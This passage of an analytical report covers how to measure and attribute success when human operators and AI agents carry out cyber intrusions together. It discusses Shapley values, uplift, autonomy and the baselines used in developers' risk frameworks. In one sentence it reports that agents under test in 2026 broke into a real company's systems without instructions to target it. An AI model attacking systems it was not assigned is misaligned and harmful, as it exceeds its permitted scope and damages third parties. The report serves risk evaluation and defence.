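On the difference scale, assigning operators to 100 agent runs would produce 20 more successful intrusions, while assigning them to 100 runs of conventional tooling would produce 15 more. A group with a limited number of operators would therefore do better to pair them with agents. On the ratio scale, the operator's effect is larger with conventional tooling, because the operator quadruples the tooling's success rate but raises the agent's by only half. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about a scarce drug, which can cure fewer people per 100 doses in the group where it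 multiplies the cure rate by more.

Epidemiologists have largely accepted the additive scale for measuring interaction when making public health decisions. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) traces the argument to Kenneth Rothman, who held that researchers should assess biological interaction as a departure from the sum of the separate effects. By 2007, the STROBE statement, a set of reporting guidelines for observational studies, described a consensus that absolute risks suit public health and clinical decisions better than relative risks.

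A positive difference interaction can also show that some intrusions needed both parties, provided that neither party ever spoils a run that would have succeeded without it. Under this assumption, every run that would succeed with the tooling alone would also succeed with the human alone and with the agent alone. At most 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.55 of runs would therefore succeed for at least one party working alone. The team succeeds in 0.60, so at least 5 runs in 100 succeed only when the two work together. Without the assumption, these successes may not overlap in this way, so the limit rises to 0.60 and we can no longer conclude from the data that any run needed both.

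The main reply is that a count of extra intrusions applies only to the targets where it was measured. An operator who adds 20 points on one set of challenges may add 2 on a harder set or on real networks. This is a good reason not to present the difference as a fixed property of the operator, but it does not make a ratio a better guide to where to send operators.

### The case for ratios and odds

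Evaluators often want to predict results on untested targets, which requires an effect that stays the same from one set of targets to another. The predictions depend heavily on which effect they assume is constant. The table shows four ways to apply the operator's effect on the agent, measured in the running example, to a harder and an easier set of targets.

| Assumption about the operator | Team success if agent alone gets 0.10 | Team success if agent alone gets 0.90 |
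|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.20 to success | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Multiplies success by 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| Multiplies the odds by 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Multiplies failure by 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Only odds and failure ratios give possible answers in both columns. For the harder set, the predictions range from 0.15 to 0.40.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that relative effects carry over from one setting to another better than absolute differences do. A review cited by VanderWeele and Knol examined 125 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same treatment, and found detectable variation between trials in 47% of them when effects were measured as differences and in 35% when they were measured as odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol caution that tests on the difference scale may be better at detecting variation. Medical treatments may also be a poor guide to intrusions.

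*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) argues that the risk difference is easier to generalise than other measures. Applying it to a new population requires adjusting only for features that change the treatment's effect, while other measures usually also require adjusting for features that affect the baseline risk. For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as an intrusion, this result holds only over part of the range of baseline risk, because a fixed change would eventually push the probability below 0 or above 1.

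The failure ratio has the clearest justification, though evaluators seldom use it. In 1958 the biostatistician Mindel Sheps argued that when a factor makes an event more likely, researchers should count the cases in which the event does not happen. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, give conditions under which the failure ratio stays the same between groups. It would stay the same between sets of targets if the operator never made the agent fail where it would have succeeded alone, and had the same chance of finding a way in on every target, however likely the agent was to succeed there. An operator who finds a way in on a third of runs would then remove a third of the agent's failures on any set. Targets that are hard for both break the second condition, because the operator will find a way in less often where the agent is also more likely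 to fail.

The ratio interaction also changes sign when failures are counted instead of successes. The operator reduces the failure rate from 0.95 to 0.80 without the agent, a 16% cut, and from 0.60 to 0.40 with the agent, a 33% cut. The operator and agent now appear to strengthen each other's effects, whereas the ratio of successes showed their combined effect falling short of the product of their separate effects. If an evaluator writes only that the analysis used "relative effects", readers can't tell which of these results to expect.

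### Fixing the scale in advance

The same four rates can support opposite conclusions on different scales, so an evaluator should choose the scale before seeing results, based on the decision the study is meant to inform. Differences suit questions about how many more intrusions would succeed or where a limited number of operators would help most. The side-by-side standard suits the question of whether working together beats working separately. Odds or failure ratios are usually better for predictions about other targets, but the evaluator should explain why the chosen effect should stay constant across targets and, if possible, test whether it does on a second set of targets.

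Whichever scale is used, the report should give all four success rates and the number of runs behind each. Researchers often leave out what others would need to recalculate the result. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies from leading journals, of which 61% assessed interaction in some way and only one reported an additive measure. Suppose a study of intrusions reports only that adding the operator multiplies the success rate by 4 without the agent and by 1.5 with it. A reader could calculate the interaction on the ratio scale (0.38), but not whether the agent alone outperforms the human alone, or whether adding operators to agents produces more extra intrusions than adding them to conventional tools.

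## Splitting credit with the Shapley value

The four success rates are everything a two-by-two comparison can measure, but people who ask about credit usually want one number for the operator and one for the agent. The Shapley value is a standard way to get these numbers. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players achieves together. A party's Shapley value is what it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join.

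### Averaging over the two orders

In the running example, the team succeeds in 0.60 of runs and conventional tooling in 0.05, which leaves a gain of 0.55 to divide. The two parties, the operator and the agent, can join in only two orders.

| Order of joining | Operator adds | Agent adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, then agent | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Agent, then operator | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.55 |
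| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.175 (32%)** | **0.375 (68%)** | **0.55** |

In either order, the two parties' contributions sum to 0.55 because together they cover the full change from the tooling to the team. A party's first-in contribution is what it adds to the tooling, and its last-in contribution is what the team would lose without it. The two first-in contributions sum to 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50, which is 0.05 too low because they leave out the interaction on the difference scale. The two last-in contributions sum to 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, which is 0.05 too high because they count the interaction twice. The Shapley value gives each party its first-in contribution plus 0.025, half the interaction.

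The same holds for larger groups. Climate modellers had two methods for dividing a simulated change among its causes. One averaged over all orders, and the other calculated every interaction and split it equally among the factors involved. The results matched for up to four factors. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) shows that both methods compute the Shapley value, so they match for any number of factors. The interactions can be large. In Jansma's simulation of 14 influences on the climate, the first-in contributions added up to 109 of the 141 degree-years of warming above 2°C, which left 23% unassigned.

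With two parties, each party's Shapley value equals its main effect in a two-by-two factorial experiment, because both are the unweighted average of the party's two simple effects. Published main effects from such an experiment are therefore already Shapley values.

### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists reached the same formula while dividing the burden of a disease among its risk factors. A factor's attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not occur without it. The fractions for several factors can add up to more than 100%, so in 1995 Eide and Gefeller proposed removing the factors one after another and averaging each factor's effect over all removal orders. *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies* (Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2016) sets out the calculation.

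In the running example, the "cases" are the team's successes. Removing the operator first cuts the success rate of 0.60 by 0.20, which eliminates 33% of the team's successes, and then removing the agent eliminates another 58% of the original total. In the other order, removing the agent eliminates 67% and removing the operator eliminates 25%. The averages are 29% for the operator and 62.5% for the agent. The remaining 8% are successes that the tooling would have achieved without either of them.

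The operator's credit is still 0.175, but that is 32% of the gain over tooling and 29% of all the team's successes, so any published percentage should be given with its denominator.

### The four axioms

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gain.
- **Symmetry:** two parties that add the same amount in every situation get the same share.
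- **Null player:** a party that never changes the success rate gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if an analyst adds two sets of results together, each party's credit for the sum is the sum of its credits for the two sets.

In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider efficiency and the null-player condition very natural but find additivity harder to defend, because the results being added may depend on one another.

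Additivity is a fairly harmless condition for success rates, because it is hard to see why anyone's credit should depend on whether the analyst pools groups of targets before or after dividing it. Suppose half the targets show gains over tooling of 0.30 for the human alone, 0.20 for the agent alone and 0.60 for the team, and the other half show gains of 0, 0.50 and 0.50. Pooling the two halves gives the running example. The operator's Shapley value is 0.35 on the first half and 0 on the second, and the average is 0.175, the same as in the pooled table. A rule that divides the team's gain in proportion to first-in contributions satisfies the other three conditions here, but it gives the operator 0.18 if the analyst works group by group and 0.165 if the analyst pools first.

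Additivity is misleading when some successes are worth less than others. If ten offices share the same data, a group needs to enter only one of them to get it. A second entry is worth nothing, so adding up the credit from ten separate tables doesn't give the credit for getting the data. The evaluator needs a new table in which success means entering at least one office.

Symmetry is more doubtful here. Additivity lets the analyst separate the interaction from the rest of the table, and symmetry then requires splitting it equally, because neither party produces any of it alone. But the operator can choose whether to use the agent, while the agent usually can't choose whether to work with the operator. Some people will think this difference should affect credit, and the four success rates don't reflect it.

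Efficiency can also be disputed, since it assumes a fixed amount to divide. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate over whether fractions can sum to more than 100%. Those who say they can argue that several factors can contribute to the same case. Anyone who takes that view of intrusions should report last-in contributions and not call them shares.

### Necessary, sufficient and harmful parties

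Extreme cases show what the rule can and can't distinguish.

| Case | Neither | Human alone | Agent alone | Team | Operator's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Either sufficient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Operator lowers success slightly | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.625 |
| Operator lowers success more | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.025 | 0.575 |

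In the first two rows, an even split seems fair, and it avoids the totals of 200% and 0% that last-in contributions would give. But the 50–50 split doesn't show whether stopping one party would prevent the intrusions. Stopping either party prevents every intrusion in the first row and none in the second. The interaction, which is +1 in the first row and −1 in the second, distinguishes the two situations.

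In the third row, the Shapley value fails to flag a harmful operator. The operator lowers the agent's success rate by 10 percentage points but still has a positive value, because the 0.15 for improving on the tooling outweighs the −0.10 for interfering with the agent. The value turns negative only when the damage exceeds what the operator adds to the tooling.

An operator is harmful if the team succeeds less often than the agent alone, but the sign of the operator's Shapley value doesn't reliably show this. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose Shapley values for training teams of language-model agents, and write that a negative value means the system performs better without that player. However, an operator who helps the agent can have a negative value if they do much worse alone than unattended tooling. A harmful operator can also have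 a positive value, as in the third row.

Negative values also make percentages hard to read. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used the Shapley value to explain a structural gap between an AI social network and a human one. Its four factors received 81.6%, 64.8%, 32.3% and −78.7%. These total 100%, but the first factor isn't responsible for four-fifths of the gap in any ordinary sense. When a value is negative, credit is clearer in success-rate points than in percentages of the total.

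### What moves the shares

The agent's Shapley value minus the operator's always equals the agent-alone rate minus the human-alone rate, because the other two cells affect both values equally. The difference is 0.20 in the running example.

| Change to the running example | Operator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 (32%) | 0.375 (68%) |
| Tooling never succeeds | 0.200 (33%) | 0.400 (67%) |
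| Tooling succeeds in 0.20 of runs | 0.100 (25%) | 0.300 (75%) |
| Team succeeds in 0.80 of runs | 0.275 (37%) | 0.475 (63%) |

Better tooling lowers both parties' credit by the same number of points, so the weaker party loses a larger proportion. An evaluator who enters zero for the tooling without running it on its own gives half of the tooling's successes to the operator and half to the agent. Better teamwork moves the split towards 50–50, even if the improvement came entirely from the operator learning to direct the agent well. Events during a team run can't favour one party over the other unless they change what counts as success.

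Changing the definition of success can matter more than either. Suppose evaluators score the same runs under two definitions. If they count any initial entry as a success, the success rates are 0.30 with neither operator nor agent, 0.50 with the operator alone, 0.85 with the agent alone and 0.90 with both, and the operator gets 21% of the credit. If they count only full control of the network, the rates are 0, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 in the same order, and the operator gets 50%.

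The shares also make a poor basis for rewards. Suppose an operator can choose a stronger agent that succeeds in 0.55 of runs alone and 0.65 with the operator's help. The operator's value would be 0.125 with this agent, compared with 0.175 with the weaker agent in the running example. An operator whose pay depended on this value would choose the weaker agent, and the team would succeed less often. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove more generally that any rule satisfying efficiency, the null-player condition and a weakened form of additivity can reward the person who chooses how to do the work for picking the worst option. They avoid this with a rule that gives equal credit to everyone who could have affected the result, but that rule does not measure how much anyone contributed.

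### When the operator launches the agent

If an agent never runs until an operator starts it, an order in which the agent joins first may seem unrealistic. Doron-Arad and Mossel mention several variants of the Shapley value that address this, including values with precedence constraints and the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020). These methods generally rule out some orders or give them less weight. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, do something similar for diseases, dividing the total attributable fraction along a set sequence of risk factors.

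If only the operator-first order counts, the operator gets 0.15 and the agent 0.40, or 27% and 73%. The operator's credit falls because a positive interaction goes entirely to whoever joins last. This may surprise anyone who thinks launching the agent deserves extra credit. When the interaction is negative, joining first is an advantage, so the operator would get all the credit for a target that either party could compromise alone.

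A larger question is whether launching the agent counts as a contribution. Under the working rule that an agent acts alone when people fix all their input before the run, launching is part of the set-up and the agent-alone rate stays at 0.40. If evaluators credit launching to the operator, an agent without an operator never starts, and the agent-alone rate falls to 0.05, the rate for the tooling alone. The operator's Shapley value then doubles to 0.35, or 64% of the gain, even though the runs themselves haven't changed. The operator-first split never uses the agent-alone rate, so it avoids this dispute but can't show whether the agent needed the operator for anything except starting.

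When we leave a party out of the calculation, we also have to assume it was absent from the start. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, stress that "removing" a risk factor means imagining a population that never had it. They also warn that factors affect one another. For example, a change in diet alters blood pressure, so it changes what a later blood pressure treatment can achieve. Ignoring such links can badly bias the result for a particular order of removal, although the average over orders may be less biased because some of the errors cancel.

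An operator likewise changes what an agent does next. If an analyst deletes the operator's messages from a log but keeps the agent's later actions, the log still doesn't show what the agent would have done alone. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of agents to use tools, estimates credit in roughly this way, by masking one agent's work and keeping what the others did. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the log only up to the absent agent's first turn and letting the remaining agents continue from there, which is closer to a real run without that agent. They have not tested their framework.

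### Shares and predictions

Defenders who want to know how many intrusions they would prevent by denying attackers an agent need the agent's last-in contribution, not its Shapley value. The last-in contribution is what the team would lose if that party left. In the running example, this is 0.20 for the operator, whose Shapley value is 0.175, and 0.40 for the agent, whose Shapley value is 0.375. The differences are small only because the interaction is small. Where either party is sufficient on its own, each gets half the credit even though removing one would change nothing.

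A party's share is also not the proportion of successes that it caused. *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure* (Fuchs and Berger, 2004) makes this objection to average attributable fractions in epidemiology. In the running example, the operator's share is 29% of team successes, but the probability that a given success needed the operator is at least 33%.

Researchers who train groups of AI agents often want to know how much each agent contributed, and some use last-in contributions. *Who Deserves the Reward?* calls its method Shapley-based, but it credits each worker agent with the team's result minus the result without that worker. In the running example, this would give 0.20 and 0.40 and overstate the total. The planner, whose role most resembles an operator's, gets a fraction of its workers' average positive credit, so its share isn't based on a comparison with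 a team that lacks a planner.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares last-in credit with an approximate Shapley value. Last-in credit did better on the strictest measures of performance, and the two were similar on a looser one. The paper explains this by saying that averaging over many groupings dilutes the credit for decisive moves while steadily rewarding routine contributions. Part of the difference may also come from using too few orders. That can't happen with two parties, because there are only two orders, but dilution still can. An operator whose hint rescues a hard run may look unimportant after the hint's value is averaged with how little that operator achieves without the agent.

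Dividing the interaction equally is still a convention, and how much it matters depends on the table. In the running example, the operator could receive from 27% to 36% of the gain, depending on who gets the interaction. When both parties are necessary, the range is 0% to 100%, and the 50% split comes entirely from the convention. Evaluators can show readers how much the convention matters by publishing the first-in and last-in contributions alongside the Shapley value.

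### Applications to people working with AI

The closest published application of the Shapley value to a person and an AI system comes from medicine. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed case, they estimated that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. They attributed 45.6% of the override's effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. They used the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI.

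The method divides the effect of one changed decision, whereas the two-by-two table divides the success of the whole collaboration. It could show why a single instruction to an agent mattered so much. But it requires a causal model of how the operator, the agent and the target would each have responded, plus assumptions that the observed runs cannot confirm. Such a model is easier to get from a simulator than from a live intrusion.

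Credit for a success also differs from blame for harm, so an agent's 68% share of the credit for an intrusion doesn't relieve its operator of 68% of the blame. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley-based methods assign blame to whoever contributes more, which may not match people's sense of responsibility. They instead consider what each party should have known and whether the AI asked a person to step in.

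### Separating the model from its software

An agent consists of an AI model and the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. Counting the model and the software separately, alongside the human operator, gives three players and eight cells. The invented rates below extend the running example. The model can't act on its own without the software, and the software does nothing without a model.

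| Parties present | Operator absent | Operator present |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model nor software | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Model only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Software only | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Model and software | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Three parties can join in six orders. The operator joins first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two, once after the model and once after the software. The operator's value is therefore

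(2 × 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 2 × 0.20) / 6 = 0.192.

The same calculation gives the model 0.217 and the software 0.142, and the three values add up to 0.55. The operator's share has risen from 32% to 35%, although the operator did nothing differently. The increase comes from a case the two-party table left out, where the operator uses the model as a chatbot. Operator shares are therefore not directly comparable between studies that divide the agent into different numbers of parts.

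With three parties, the Shapley value no longer equals the main effect, because it gives more weight to the effects of joining first or last. The main effect weights the operator's four simple effects equally and comes to 0.20. The three parties' main effects add up to 0.575, which is more than the total credit to be divided.

In real experiments, evaluators also have to decide what "absent" means for each part. They could replace the model with an older one, or the software with a basic loop that only passes commands back and forth. Yang and colleagues similarly replace an absent agent with a fixed baseline, which may do nothing or be a reference model. A stronger replacement usually reduces the credit of the part it replaces, so evaluators should name the replacement they used.

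*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value as a reference for a medical workflow with three AI agents. The agents solve separate parts of the problem without interacting, so each adds the same amount regardless of the order in which they are added, and the choice of attribution rule makes little difference. In an intrusion, operators, models and software depend on one another much more.

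Each added party doubles the number of cells, so Jansma's 14 climate factors required 16,384 simulations for an exact answer. Sampling some of the orders reduces the work but can't make up for imprecise rates in the cells. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a medical study of 1,306 people, estimated all 32 combinations of five risk factors. The largest Shapley value was 0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.013 to 0.049, and none of the five differed detectably from zero. A ranking of operator, model and software could be just as uncertain, even with all eight cells filled.

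## Choosing the comparison for misuse and for autonomy

Shares of credit describe how a success came about. People deciding whether to release an agent, restrict it or defend against it need to know what would change, which requires subtracting one cell of the two-by-two table from another. The right pair of cells depends on the danger they are considering.

To assess misuse, an evaluator measures uplift, which is how much a person gains from having the agent. To assess autonomy, the evaluator measures how often the agent succeeds with no one directing it, either using the agent-alone rate as it stands or subtracting the rate for unattended tooling. To assess how far attacks depend on skilled people, the evaluator subtracts agent-alone success from team success, which gives the success attackers would lose without the operator.

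Two more invented agents show how much the answers can differ. Agent X has a success rate of 0.05 alone and 0.70 with an operator, while Agent Y's rate is 0.65 either way. The human-alone rate is still 0.20, and the tooling rate is still 0.05.

| Concern | Calculation | Running example | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Team − human alone | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Autonomy, absolute | Agent alone | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
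| Autonomy, above tooling | Agent alone − neither | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Reliance on operators | Team − agent alone | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0 |

X offers a person the largest gain of the three, but does no better than ordinary tooling until a person directs it. Y needs no operator, so its extra intrusions would continue if attackers ran short of skilled operators, while X's would disappear. An evaluator who measured only uplift would miss this difference and call X slightly more dangerous than Y. An evaluator who tested only autonomy would wrongly pass X as harmless.

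### Gains to a person who misuses an agent

Uplift measures how much an attacker gains by working with the agent in the way the trial prescribes. An attacker could also start the agent and let it work alone. If the human alone succeeds in 0.20 of runs, the team in 0.70 and the agent alone in 0.80, the uplift is 0.50, but the attacker gains 0.60 by letting the agent work alone. For misuse, it is therefore better to subtract the human-alone rate from the higher of the team and agent-alone rates, provided that attackers can find out which arrangement works better.

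Success per run also leaves out how many people attack and how often. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate yearly damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They distinguish "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. In the running example, the agent triples the operator's success rate. If it also doubled the number of attackers and let each make ten times as many attempts, expected damage would rise 60-fold, but a trial measuring success per run would detect only the tripling.

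The baseline in these models is negligible or no use of AI. In seven of nine attack scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above that baseline, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The estimates are judgements by experts and by language models playing experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts' estimates varied much more for numbers of attackers and attempts than for probabilities of success, so volume uplift, which trials do not measure, is also hard to estimate from expert judgement.

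### Agents with no one directing them

For autonomy, the absolute agent-alone success rate matters to someone who has to contain an agent, because the target is compromised whether or not a script could have done the same. Subtracting the success rate of unattended tooling shows how much of the danger is new. If the tooling succeeded in 35% of runs and the agent in 40%, the agent would add little to the existing danger.

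Neither figure requires human participants, so evaluators can test many models quickly. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the 32-step corporate range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computation used during the run, so each doubling of computation added roughly the same amount of progress. The institute saw no plateau, so an absolute rate describes an agent at a stated amount of computation, and a better-funded attacker may get more from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards before release, accordingly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

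An agent-alone test also gives the agent a target, so it measures the agent's ability to attack, not its inclination to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, without instructions to target it. The success rate on assigned targets doesn't show how often an agent will attack a target nobody assigned. To measure that, evaluators need to give agents a harmless goal and count how many runs end in an attack.

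### Skilled people as a limit on attacks

Defenders sometimes count on a shortage of skilled attackers. The success rate of the human-agent team minus that of the agent alone measures how much protection this shortage provides per run, but only for the kind of operator in the trial. Even if an expert raises the success rate by 0.20, a novice might not raise it at all.

The shortage also offers less protection when one operator can serve several agents. At the ratio of human to agent time in the GTG-1002 sequence, one person could in principle direct 24 to 30 such sequences at once. Even if every successful run needed an operator, a few operators could support many intrusions. The subtraction alone doesn't show this, because it counts an operator who spends two minutes on a run the same as one who spends all day.

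### Different versions of "human alone"

A person working without the agent still has other tools, which the evaluator chooses. In an example with invented rates, the team's rate stays at 0.60 and only the control group's equipment changes.

| What the human has | Human alone | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Search engine and conventional tools | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus last year's chatbot | 0.30 | 0.30 |
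| The same, plus a freely downloadable agent | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Each of these figures is correct, but they measure different things. A control group with only a search engine lacks the scanners and other tools that the team has, so the 0.50 mixes the effect of the agent with the effect of the tools. Giving both groups conventional tools isolates what AI adds to an ordinary attacker of a few years ago. Giving the control group last year's chatbot shows what has changed since then.

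When a developer asks what attackers would do if it did not release its new model, the baseline should include freely downloadable agents, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that, after clear misuse, a company can withdraw models it serves from its own computers. An evaluator who includes another company's hosted model in the baseline therefore assumes that it will stay available to attackers.

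Evaluators who use "last year's model" as the comparison should name the model and the date, because scores can change quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These scores are for models, not for people using them, but a control group with the November model would probably start from a much higher level than one with the August model.

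Participants can also change the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned AI use by control groups among the threats to such trials, and cites interviews with 16 practitioners who described users' baselines shifting as AI spread. If a third of the running example's control group secretly used the agent, its success rate would be 0.33 and the measured uplift would be 0.27 instead of 0.40. The paper also notes that many capability thresholds refer to increasing human abilities without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI.

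Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models provide. Such a rule would also need to specify the baseline. Otherwise, given the invented results above, one developer could report an uplift of 0.10 and a stricter one 0.50 for the same agent.

### RAND's re-test of June 2026

The re-test by Sperisen and colleagues shows how much a comparison can change in less than a year. In RAND's earlier trial, participants had up to eight hours, and the assisted group could use frontier chatbots from August 2025. The gain from AI was not statistically significant. Almost none of the novices or technical users solved the harder challenges, though some of the technical users had a background in cybersecurity.

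The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two publicly available models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and minimal human help when a process hung. RAND concludes that, as of April 2026, anyone who can install Claude Code can solve challenges that novices and fairly advanced users could not solve in 2025.

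The trial's finding could have been right about chatbots in August 2025 and still a poor guide to what attackers could do the following April. The re-test also changes what these challenges can measure, because Claude Code can already solve all of them. Unaided people solve the harder ones close to 0% of the time, so a new model that solves the whole set would show nearly the maximum possible uplift over unaided people. Its uplift over people who already have Claude Code might be zero, even if it were far more capable than Claude Code.

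The re-test lacks a team condition. RAND did not randomly assign people to work with Claude Code, so nobody knows how often novices would succeed with it. They might stop the agent too early, misdirect it or accept a false report of success. The researchers who restarted hung processes at least knew that every challenge had a solution. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using language models on biology tasks often did worse than the models alone, and the same could happen here.

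The claim about misuse still holds if the operator is fairly clumsy. Unaided people almost never solve the harder challenges, so the uplift on those challenges nearly equals the team's success rate. If novices with Claude Code succeeded on only 70% of them, their uplift would still be close to 70 percentage points.

The test is limited as evidence about real networks because its targets were passive and it measured only offence. Sperisen and colleagues call for future tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and they note that AI may also be helping defenders. A large gain on these challenges could therefore shrink or disappear against an organisation whose defenders have the same models.

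### Arguments for marginal and absolute thresholds

A marginal threshold limits how much a model may add to what attackers already have, while an absolute threshold limits what the model, or a person using it, can do in total. The two diverge when the baseline includes earlier AI. Suppose the human alone succeeds in 20% of runs and developers release four models in turn, with the second being the agent in the running example.

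| Model | Team success | Gain over no AI | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

If the rule allows any model that raises the success rate by no more than 0.25 over the best model already available, all four models pass. From the first model to the fourth, the measured gain over the previous model halves, while the team's success rate more than doubles. The gain shrinks partly because the success rate can't exceed 1. Once the third model is in the baseline, no later model can add more than 0.25, so the rule no longer restricts any model on these targets.

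The case for marginal thresholds is that they measure the consequences of a decision. If a freely downloadable agent already brings the team to 0.60 and a new one would bring it to 0.62, blocking the new one prevents at most 2 intrusions in 100 runs and may deny defenders a useful tool. An absolute limit of 0.50 would block it anyway. The *Preparedness Framework* accepts a version of this argument. OpenAI says that if another developer releases a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards, the baseline risk rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it. OpenAI may then relax its safeguards if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. If every developer followed this clause, safeguards could fall to just above those of the least careful one.

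Defenders of absolute thresholds can reply that marginal reasoning leaves no developer responsible. Suppose two companies each release an agent that brings the team from 0.20 to 0.60. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own agent would change nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. This is overdetermination again, with developers in place of the operator and the agent. Together the two releases add 0.40, but a test that removes one release at a time attributes none of it to either. Hospitals and utilities also have to defend against the total, whichever release it came from.

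Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds more generally. A benchmark score leaves out who attacks, how often and with what result, so it can't show how much risk a safeguard removes. They want regulators to limit expected harm instead, though their own estimates are still too uncertain to serve as limits.

The marginal comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding on a single release, as long as the baseline contains only what attackers will certainly keep. Governments and defenders planning for the next few years need the absolute rate. A baseline with a fixed date, such as the tools of 2021, prevents the slow drift in the table and still measures what AI adds. But it is hard to use in practice, because few participants now work as people did in 2021, and old tools may fail against newer targets for reasons unrelated to AI.

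### Baselines in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI's documents use several of these comparisons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates the company's thresholds as risk tiers. It serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

| Threshold | Comparison | Baseline |
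|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | What novices gain | Tools available in 2021 |
| AI self-improvement, High | What OpenAI's researchers gain | Researchers in 2024 |
| Cyber, High | Removing "existing bottlenecks", including by automation | No date |
| Cyber, Critical | Agent alone, absolute | None needed |
| Cyber, Tier 1 | May be equivalent to public resources | Moves with those resources |
| Cyber, Tier 2 | "Uplift to small organizations" | No date |

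The *Preparedness Framework* tracks a category of risk only if people could not cause the harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI. That test determines whether OpenAI tracks cyber capability at all, but the High threshold for cyber doesn't repeat the date. The omission matters when another company's agent has already automated some part of an attack, because a new model that automates the same part removes a bottleneck relative to 2021 but not relative to the present.

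The commentary on the framework makes a different objection, that the High threshold requires automation although AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. Agent X, for example, gives human attackers an uplift of 0.50 but succeeds no more often alone than a script does, so tests of the agent alone would miss the uplift. X might still qualify as High, because the framework says "including by automating", which allows for other ways of removing a bottleneck.

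The lowest cyber tier covers assistance "equivalent to publicly available resources". As downloadable agents improve, more assistance can fit that description without any change to the text. The second tier limits this drift because certain abilities, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, would place a model there regardless of what else is publicly available.

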